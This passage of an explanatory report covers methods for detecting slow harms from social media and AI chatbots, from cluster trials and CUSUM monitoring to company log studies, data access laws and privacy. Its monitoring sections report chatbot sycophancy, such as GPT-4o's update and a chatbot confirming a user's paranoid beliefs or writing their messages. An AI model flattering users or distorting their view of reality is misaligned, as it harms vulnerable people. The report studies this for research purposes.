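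The college effect is larger than the trial effect, which is what we would expect if spillover did harm. But the college estimate has a standard error of 0.033, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15 SD, so the gap could easily be chance. The studies also differ in many other ways. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that early Facebook had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The college study covered students over several semesters, and the effect seemed to grow the longer they had access, whereas the trial compared adults who differed by five weeks of use. People who left Instagram in 2020 spent all the time they saved on other apps, but students in 2004 had few similar sites. Participants in the trial also knew that they were being paid to quit, and people who would not leave for $25 a week never took part.

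Braghieri and colleagues made a closer comparison between severe depression, which rose by 0.07 SD at the colleges, and feeling depressed in a smaller deactivation trial from 2020, where the effect was 0.09 SD. They say this similarity is consistent with most of the harm coming from students' own use, but urge caution because the studies are so different. They also calculate that if only the 15% or so of students who did not join had suffered, each would have had to worsen by an implausible 0.57 SD. Harm to non-users is therefore unlikely to account for most of the effect, but there could still be a spillover that harms users and non-users alike, as in the worked example.

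### Users who would rather nobody used it

People's own choices provide another kind of evidence. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok on their own and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $24 for everyone taking part on their campus, themselves included, to leave TikTok together, and $6 for the same group to leave Instagram. 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence.

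Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would rather it did not exist. Among users who wished the platform away, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices. According to a draft of the study, the researchers promised to go ahead with the collective shutdown if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%. Students did not show the same desire to get rid of map apps, so a general dislike of technology or the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the result.

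A similar trap may exist for AI in schools. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child. The average rose by more than 60%, or about $11, when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read that pupils in the Turkish trial did worse in mathematics after practising with a chatbot. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but did not change what they would pay. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student used AI from 44% to 57%. According to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), about 20% of parents cited fear of their child falling behind as a reason for their decision.

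These studies measure what people want, and people can be wrong about what harms them. But they show why high adoption is poor evidence that a product benefits its users. They also suggest that quitting a product alone has different effects from quitting as a group, since someone who quits alone misses what friends are still sharing.

What people do instead also depends on whether others leave. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 young TikTok users just before a possible national ban. When users considered leaving TikTok by themselves, Snapchat became more valuable to about as many of them as it became less valuable to. When they considered a ban for everyone, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered those who valued it less by about 15 percentage points. The same could be true of the deactivation experiment, in which ChatGPT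 users socialised more while they went without AI. If everyone had stopped, their friends would have asked them for help too, and the effect might have been larger.

### Randomising whole schools, firms or towns

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, rather than individuals, to a treatment. In the worked example, comparing the averages of schools with no AI and schools with 80% adoption would show the full loss of 0.256 SD.

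The cost is a loss of independent information, because people in the same group resemble each other. The number of people needed grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between groups. The IRL Trial, which is testing limits on social media in the English city of Bradford, illustrates the problem. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), it aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, but it randomises only 30 to 36 school year groups. Half of these get an app that allows one hour of social media a day and none at night, for six weeks.

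With 33 year groups, m is about 136. If ρ were 2%, the factor would be 3.7, and the 4,500 pupils would provide as much information as about 1,200 unrelated ones. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would rise from 0.08 to 0.16 SD. Recruiting more pupils in the same year groups would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 33 / 0.02, or 1,650. (The trial should do somewhat better than this, because it compares year groups within the same school and surveys pupils beforehand.)

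A large collective effect can still be easier to detect than a small individual one. Under the same assumptions, detecting a loss of 0.256 SD would take about 900 pupils per condition, or seven year groups. A trial of individuals would need far more people to detect a loss of 0.02 SD. But with so few groups, one unusually good teacher or one outbreak of flu could distort the result.

Groups also have to be large enough to contain the spillover. Bradford pupils have friends in other year groups, so some effects will probably cross between conditions and make the difference look smaller. Measuring effects on wages would require randomising whole regional job markets, and measuring effects on public debate might require randomising whole countries. Larger units are fewer in number and harder to persuade to accept random assignment. Even in schools, the assignment is hard to enforce because pupils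 can use AI at home.

Researchers can separate the effect of a person's own AI use from the effect of other people's use with a saturation design, which also varies the share of people treated in each group. They might randomly assign schools to give AI to 0%, 25% or 75% of their pupils, and then choose those pupils by lot. In the worked example, non-users would lose 0.075 SD in the 25% schools and 0.225 SD in the 75% schools. This 0.15 SD gap would be evidence of spillover, whereas users and non-users within the same school would differ by only 0.02 SD.

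This design needs more schools because researchers have to divide them into groups with different shares of users. With three groups, 33 schools would leave 11 in each. Non-users are also scarce where they are most informative, in the schools where 75% of pupils are users.

### Comparing a region with a blend of others

When a single region or country changes its policy, researchers can build a synthetic control, as Yakura and colleagues did for podcasts, by blending data from other places. Suppose a region gives every pupil an AI assistant. For ten years its average exam mark has closely matched 60% of region B's mark plus 40% of region C's. A year later, B averages 70, C averages 65 and the region itself averages 64:

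effect = 64 − (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 65) = 64 − 68 = −4

The estimate covers everyone in the region, so it includes the effect on pupils who ignored the assistant.

This method requires years of comparable earlier data, and it usually has only one treated unit. To judge whether −4 could be due to chance, researchers pretend that each of the other regions changed its policy and calculate an "effect" for each. With 19 other regions, the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, even if the real effect is the most extreme of the 20. A scandal or a new curriculum that affected only the treated region would also look like an effect of AI.

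The blend also has to come from places without the treatment. If pupils in B and C already use chatbots at home, the method measures only what the official assistant adds. A ban on AI in one country might therefore become more informative than another launch. Australia has banned social media for children under 16 since December 2025. Amy Orben, who co-leads the Bradford trial and advises the Australian regulator, expected to know more about the ban's effects within a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

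### The comparison group is disappearing

All of these designs need people or places with little exposure to AI, which are becoming rare. In the 2025 survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, parents reported that 92.7% of their teenagers had encountered AI tools. If only 2% of a population remained unexposed, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 unexposed people, and they would probably be unusual in other ways.

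Random assignment does not solve this if people refuse to go without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it repeated a trial with software developers (METR, 2026). In the first trial, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the second, which began that August, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

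AI appeared to save time in the new estimates, but METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. A study of lost skill would have a similar gap, since the people least able to work without AI may be the least willing to try. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed task. These could keep more people in a trial, but a shorter trial is worse at detecting slow harm.

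Missing baselines are harder to fix. The methods in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) work readily when every group starts untreated, but not when some members of a group have already been treated. In the worked example, a study that ran from 80% to 90% adoption would measure a further average loss of 0.032 SD and miss the 0.256 SD that came before.

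Some baselines exist because someone collected the data for another purpose. A school that kept its 2019 exam papers and marks can give today's pupils the same exam, although the pandemic and changes in teaching will also affect the comparison. But nobody can measure how much a teacher trusted a good essay in 2021 unless someone asked at the time.

### What differences in use can still show

When everyone is exposed, researchers can still compare places where use grew by different amounts. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) describes the usual calculation, which divides the difference in how the outcome changed by the difference in how use changed. Suppose AI use rises from 20% to 80% in one town and from 20% to 50% in another. In the worked example, average scores fall by 0.192 SD in the first town and 0.096 SD in the second:

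effect of going from no use to full use = (−0.192 + 0.096) / (0.60 − 0.30) = −0.32

Multiplying by 0.8 gives −0.256, the true loss at 80% adoption, even though neither town was ever free of AI.

This works because each extra user in the example does the same harm. If a teacher starts to doubt every essay once a few pupils cheat, most of the damage is done by the time use reaches 20%, and later differences between towns will reveal little of it. The calculation also assumes that the effect on existing users stays the same over time, which is false for a harm that grows with continued use. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* offers alternatives without this assumption, but they require a comparison group in which the share of users stays constant. Such groups are easy to find when a policy determines who is exposed, but hard to find for AI because its use is rising almost everywhere.

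Differences in how people use AI will last longer. Contractor and Reyes let students choose whether to use AI as a tutor or have it write for them, but a school system could randomly give some schools an assistant that offers only hints and others one that supplies full answers. No pupil would have to give up AI, and comparing whole schools would capture effects on classmates and teachers. The result would show which assistant is better for a school, but not whether both groups of schools are worse off than they were in 2021.

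## How can slow harm be monitored after release, and who holds the data?

A trial that compares whole schools takes years to arrange and run, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Monitoring means repeating the same measurements at regular intervals after release and checking whether anything is getting worse. It can show researchers where they need a comparison group, but it doesn't replace one. Researchers might track how many users say they feel lonely, how pupils do in supervised exams, or how often a chatbot endorses a delusion. Anyone with enough money can collect the first two, but normally only the company that runs the chatbot can collect the third.

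### A running total that detects drift

Readings vary even when nothing has changed. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a single reading is worse than expected by three standard deviations of this ordinary variation. This works well for sudden jumps, but a slow decline can stay below that threshold for years.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead of waiting for a large one. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. After each reading, the new total is

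total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + excess − allowance)

The excess is how much worse a reading is than expected, measured in units of the usual noise. Subtracting an allowance from each excess before adding it to the running total keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a run of good readings can't hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

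Suppose an indicator worsens by a quarter of its noise level every quarter. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. Ignoring random noise, the total develops like this:

| Quarter | Excess | Excess − allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
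| 8 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes in quarter 8. The simple rule would not raise an alarm until quarter 12, a year later, because no single reading is three times the noise level away from the baseline before then.

The noise level here is much smaller than the standard deviation (SD) between people, the unit used for effect sizes. If each reading averages 10,000 people's answers, chance alone makes it vary by about 0.01 SD. Twice the noise level is then only 0.02 SD, far less than most trials can detect. But averages also vary with the seasons, the news and the mix of people who answer, so the true noise level is usually higher.

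With random noise included, a CUSUM chart with these settings takes about 10 readings on average to detect a lasting shift of one noise level, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The three-noise-level rule takes 44. For a shift of half a noise level, the averages are about 38 and 160 readings. With quarterly readings, even the CUSUM would take more than nine years on average to detect this smaller shift, so frequent readings are valuable as long as each one stays precise.

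The method also depends on a good expected level. If monitoring starts after a harm has built up, the expected level already includes the harm. Updating the expected level too readily can also hide a harm. Suppose someone in the example resets it to the latest reading at the end of each year and restarts the total. The total then never rises above 0.75, so the indicator can keep worsening without ever triggering an alarm.

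### False alarms, and alarms without a cause

When nothing has changed, a chart with these settings that detects change in both directions gives a false alarm once in 465 readings on average. The chart in the example detects only worsening, so it gives half as many, about one in 930. For one indicator read quarterly, that is one in about 230 years. A company tracking 100 indicators would get one about every 28 months with quarterly readings, or five or six a year with weekly readings. Repeated ordinary significance tests give false alarms more often. Testing one indicator 20 times carries the same 64% risk of a false alarm as testing 20 unrelated outcomes once, if the readings are independent.

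Since 2007, Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts to monitor deaths from 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 English hospital trusts. Its alerts helped trigger the investigation that uncovered severe failings at Stafford Hospital. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, calculated how many alerts chance would produce. Each chart had a 0.1% risk of a false alarm per year, so across roughly 16,500 charts, chance could account for about 49 of the 255 alerts over three years, or 19%.

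The risk of death had risen by 5% a month in the year before an alert, and it fell by 61% in the nine months after. The alerts may not explain all of this fall. Much of it came at once, although hospitals received the warning letter only about three months after the deaths crossed the threshold. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, because an alert goes out when the figures are unusually bad. Similarly, an AI company that changed its model after an alarm and saw the indicator improve would be unsure how much of the improvement came from the change.

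An alarm shows only that a rate has changed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of maternity care, recommends that investigators first check whether the data are accurate. If an alarm showed more loneliness among a chatbot's users, the cause might be a new version of the model, a harsh winter, or an influx of lonely people who had heard the chatbot was good company.

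Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, show that outsiders can monitor some things without a company's help. They analysed about 137,000 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the model's sycophantic update attracted wide attention. The method uses statistical tests that keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often researchers check the data. To monitor several topics, they divide that limit among the topics. With a limit of 5% and 50 topics, each topic gets 0.1%, which slows detection.

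When the researchers tested the method, they already knew roughly what had happened, so its performance on new posts will be a better test. Reddit users are also younger and more often male than the general population, and people post about what strikes them as new or moving, not about everything they do. More emotional use also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. About 20% of posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

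### What companies can see in their logs

AI companies can examine conversations directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's colleagues are spying on them, or write all of a user's romantic messages.

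AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and software grouped similar cases and summarised each group without identifying anyone. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

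These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. It is also weak evidence of accuracy on very rare cases. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first model also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. And since Claude models both wrote the replies and rated them, the rater may miss the same problems as the chatbot.

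The study's main limitation for detecting slow harm is that it looked at each conversation separately. It found that distortions of reality usually intensified during a conversation, but it could not follow one person from week to week and could rarely tell what people did afterwards. It found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second figure would not include someone who regretted sending a message Claude had written but never told Claude.

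Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the increase may reflect a change in who rates conversations, or users becoming more willing to confide.

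Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that 5 of 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes. If improvements cut the complaints to 10, only 60 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 8% even though the number is still 5.

OpenAI has tracked individual users over time. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names in the roughly 3 million conversations mentioned earlier. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. Most showed few emotional signs. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but a minority showed more of them over time. An average across all users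 would have hidden this minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

A survey also received 4,076 replies. Users who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers measure something real. But only about 400 respondents had talked to ChatGPT mostly in English, the only language the classifiers covered.

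Survey answers add information that logs lack. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked people's chats to their scores on a depression questionnaire. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations among people with more symptoms and 3.1% among the others. A company that looked only at conversations about mental health would therefore see little of how people with more symptoms use the product. They also did 14.2% of their chatting between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., but the data couldn't show why.

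A company could have a model estimate loneliness or depression from what people write instead of using the questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation such scores are only weak approximations, tied to the setting in which researchers developed them. Logs also end when a user leaves or switches to a rival. Like the Chinese pupils' homework marks, they don't show what people can do without AI.

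### Harm per what?

Companies also hold the figures needed to interpret incident counts. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be better at noticing or reporting failures, or use may have doubled. Telling these apart requires dividing the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but for most other uses of AI, nobody outside the company knows the figure equivalent to miles driven.

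A harm can appear to be rising or falling depending on whether it is measured per person or per conversation. Suppose a million people have 100 conversations each with a chatbot in a year, and 1,000 of them become dependent on it. The next year they have 400 conversations each, and 2,000 become dependent. The rate of new cases per person has doubled, although the rate per conversation has halved.

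| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Cases per 1,000 people | 1 | 2 |

The chatbot seems twice as safe per conversation as it was before, but twice as many people have been harmed. When harm builds up through repeated use, the number of people using the product and how long they have used it matter more than the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues' rates per conversation are clearly better than a bare count, but they don't account for either of these.

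Even a well-measured rate of harm doesn't show what caused it. Santoro gives the example of bad outcomes per medical decision made with AI. Hospitals could calculate this rate if their records showed when AI had been involved, but they would still need to compare it with the rate for decisions made without AI.

### Holding a feature back at random

A company can create such a comparison itself when it releases something new. It might withhold a new memory feature from a randomly chosen 1% of its users for a year, then compare them with everyone else. Facebook's two-year test of its quality filters, described earlier, was a random comparison of this kind.

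A company with many users can detect small effects. If it has a million users, withholding a feature from 1% of them would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in anything it records for everyone. But companies don't record skill or loneliness, so they would need to survey users about them. If only 5% of users respond, the smallest difference they could detect with the same probability rises to about 0.13 standard deviations, and the comparison is less reliable if the feature affects who responds. Companies should therefore put more effort into getting a few thousand people to keep answering surveys than into enlarging the held-out group.

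Comparing users with a held-out group measures the effect of one feature, not of AI as a whole. People in the held-out group may get the same feature from a competitor, which makes the difference look smaller. They also live in the same society as everyone else, so the comparison misses spillover from users to non-users, as individual trials do. If the feature is popular, the company will be under pressure to end the test early.

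Consent is also a problem. Companies routinely release features in stages without asking users, but Phang and colleagues believe users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. A company could ask for volunteers first and then randomly choose which of them get the feature later. The results would apply only to people who volunteer, but the comparison within that group would be fair.

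### What drug safety can and cannot teach

Medicine faces a similar problem, because the trials before a drug's approval are often too short or too small to reveal delayed or rare side effects. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients while the drug is on sale. These reports work best when a side effect is unusual and soon follows the first dose, but they are poor at revealing a slight increase in something common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long randomised trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. Heart attacks are common enough that a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Loneliness and forgotten algebra are much more common, so individual reports are even less likely to reveal that AI may be contributing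 to them.

The most useful lesson from drug monitoring is that AI needs studies that follow users over time, more than it needs a better form for reporting incidents. Drug regulators can require companies to run further studies after approval, and researchers can link prescriptions to hospital records to see who took a drug, for how long, and what happened to them. Nothing comparable exists for chatbots. The comparison has limits, though. A pill has a known dose and will have the same ingredients next year, whereas a chatbot can change overnight and people use it for everything from recipes to grief. Many outcomes that matter, such as trust or the ability to write an essay, never appear in a medical record. A painkiller also mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas a chatbot may affect people who don't use it.

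### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving outsiders access to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, publish reports and provide access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Under the law, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to people's mental well-being.

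OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so this route is still untested for chatbots. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, but someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may never use search. The Commission will have to clarify through its supervision how far the duties extend to such conversations. Researchers would also have to collect outcomes such as users' exam results themselves, because OpenAI doesn't have them.

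The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can do so. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, and asks companies to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. This access lets evaluators run more tests of a model's answers, but not of the people who use it. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the duties under the platform law, including researcher access, "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act.

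American rules mostly concern events and documents. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 assumes discrete events. Another Californian law, SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This count has no denominator, and it could rise because more users are in crisis or because the chatbot has become better at recognising them. Santoro writes that federal rules on AI in health care make companies describe their training data and how they deal with bias, but no major regulator has a method for turning counts of harm into rates. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations that give researchers access to data for studying online safety, but the Act does not itself open any company's records.

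None of these laws obliges a company to find out whether its users are slowly losing a skill.

### Privacy and conflicts of interest

The data that would reveal slow harm are among the most private. Li and colleagues warn that looking for patterns across someone's conversations must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They want companies to collect as little as possible, ask for consent, delete data after a limited time and avoid building a full psychological profile of anyone.

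Because storage was limited, Anthropic's researchers had to look for a trend in ratings instead of ordinary conversations. But a company can keep a history without keeping the text. OpenAI's classifiers recorded only categories, such as whether a conversation showed signs of loneliness. A company could store a few monthly totals for each consenting user and delete the conversations behind them. However, it would have to choose the categories in advance, so it could not go back and look for a harm that nobody had thought of.

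Monitoring a whole population is also much less intrusive than picking out individuals, and it tolerates more errors. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 10,890 people, of whom 8% are at risk. If the company contacted them all or restricted their accounts, it would mostly be bothering people who were not at risk. Li and colleagues therefore want companies to test the effects of any action a detector triggers, as well as the detector itself. The detector could still be useful for tracking a trend, provided its error rates stayed the same from one model version to the next.

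A company that measures harm from its own product has reasons not to find any, since a bad result may drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. It also chooses the indicators, the threshold and the date of publication. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so reducing that potential could make the product less popular.

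Two of the four researchers on that study worked at Anthropic when it came out, and the company still allowed them to publish an unflattering result. This is good evidence that company research can be candid, but outsiders can't know which studies went unpublished. The researchers also published their instructions for rating conversations so that other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. Independent researchers can use them too, but only on conversations they can get, for instance through data donation.

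Independent researchers could choose the indicators and thresholds in advance, and the company could run their analysis on its own computers while an auditor checks that it does so correctly. The researchers would receive only totals and would publish them whatever the result. This would be better than giving outsiders all the conversations, which would solve the conflict of interest but sacrifice privacy. For outcomes outside the chat, the researchers would recruit volunteers, test them without AI, and ask permission to link the results to the company's records of their use. None of this would require the company to see the test results or the researchers to read conversations.
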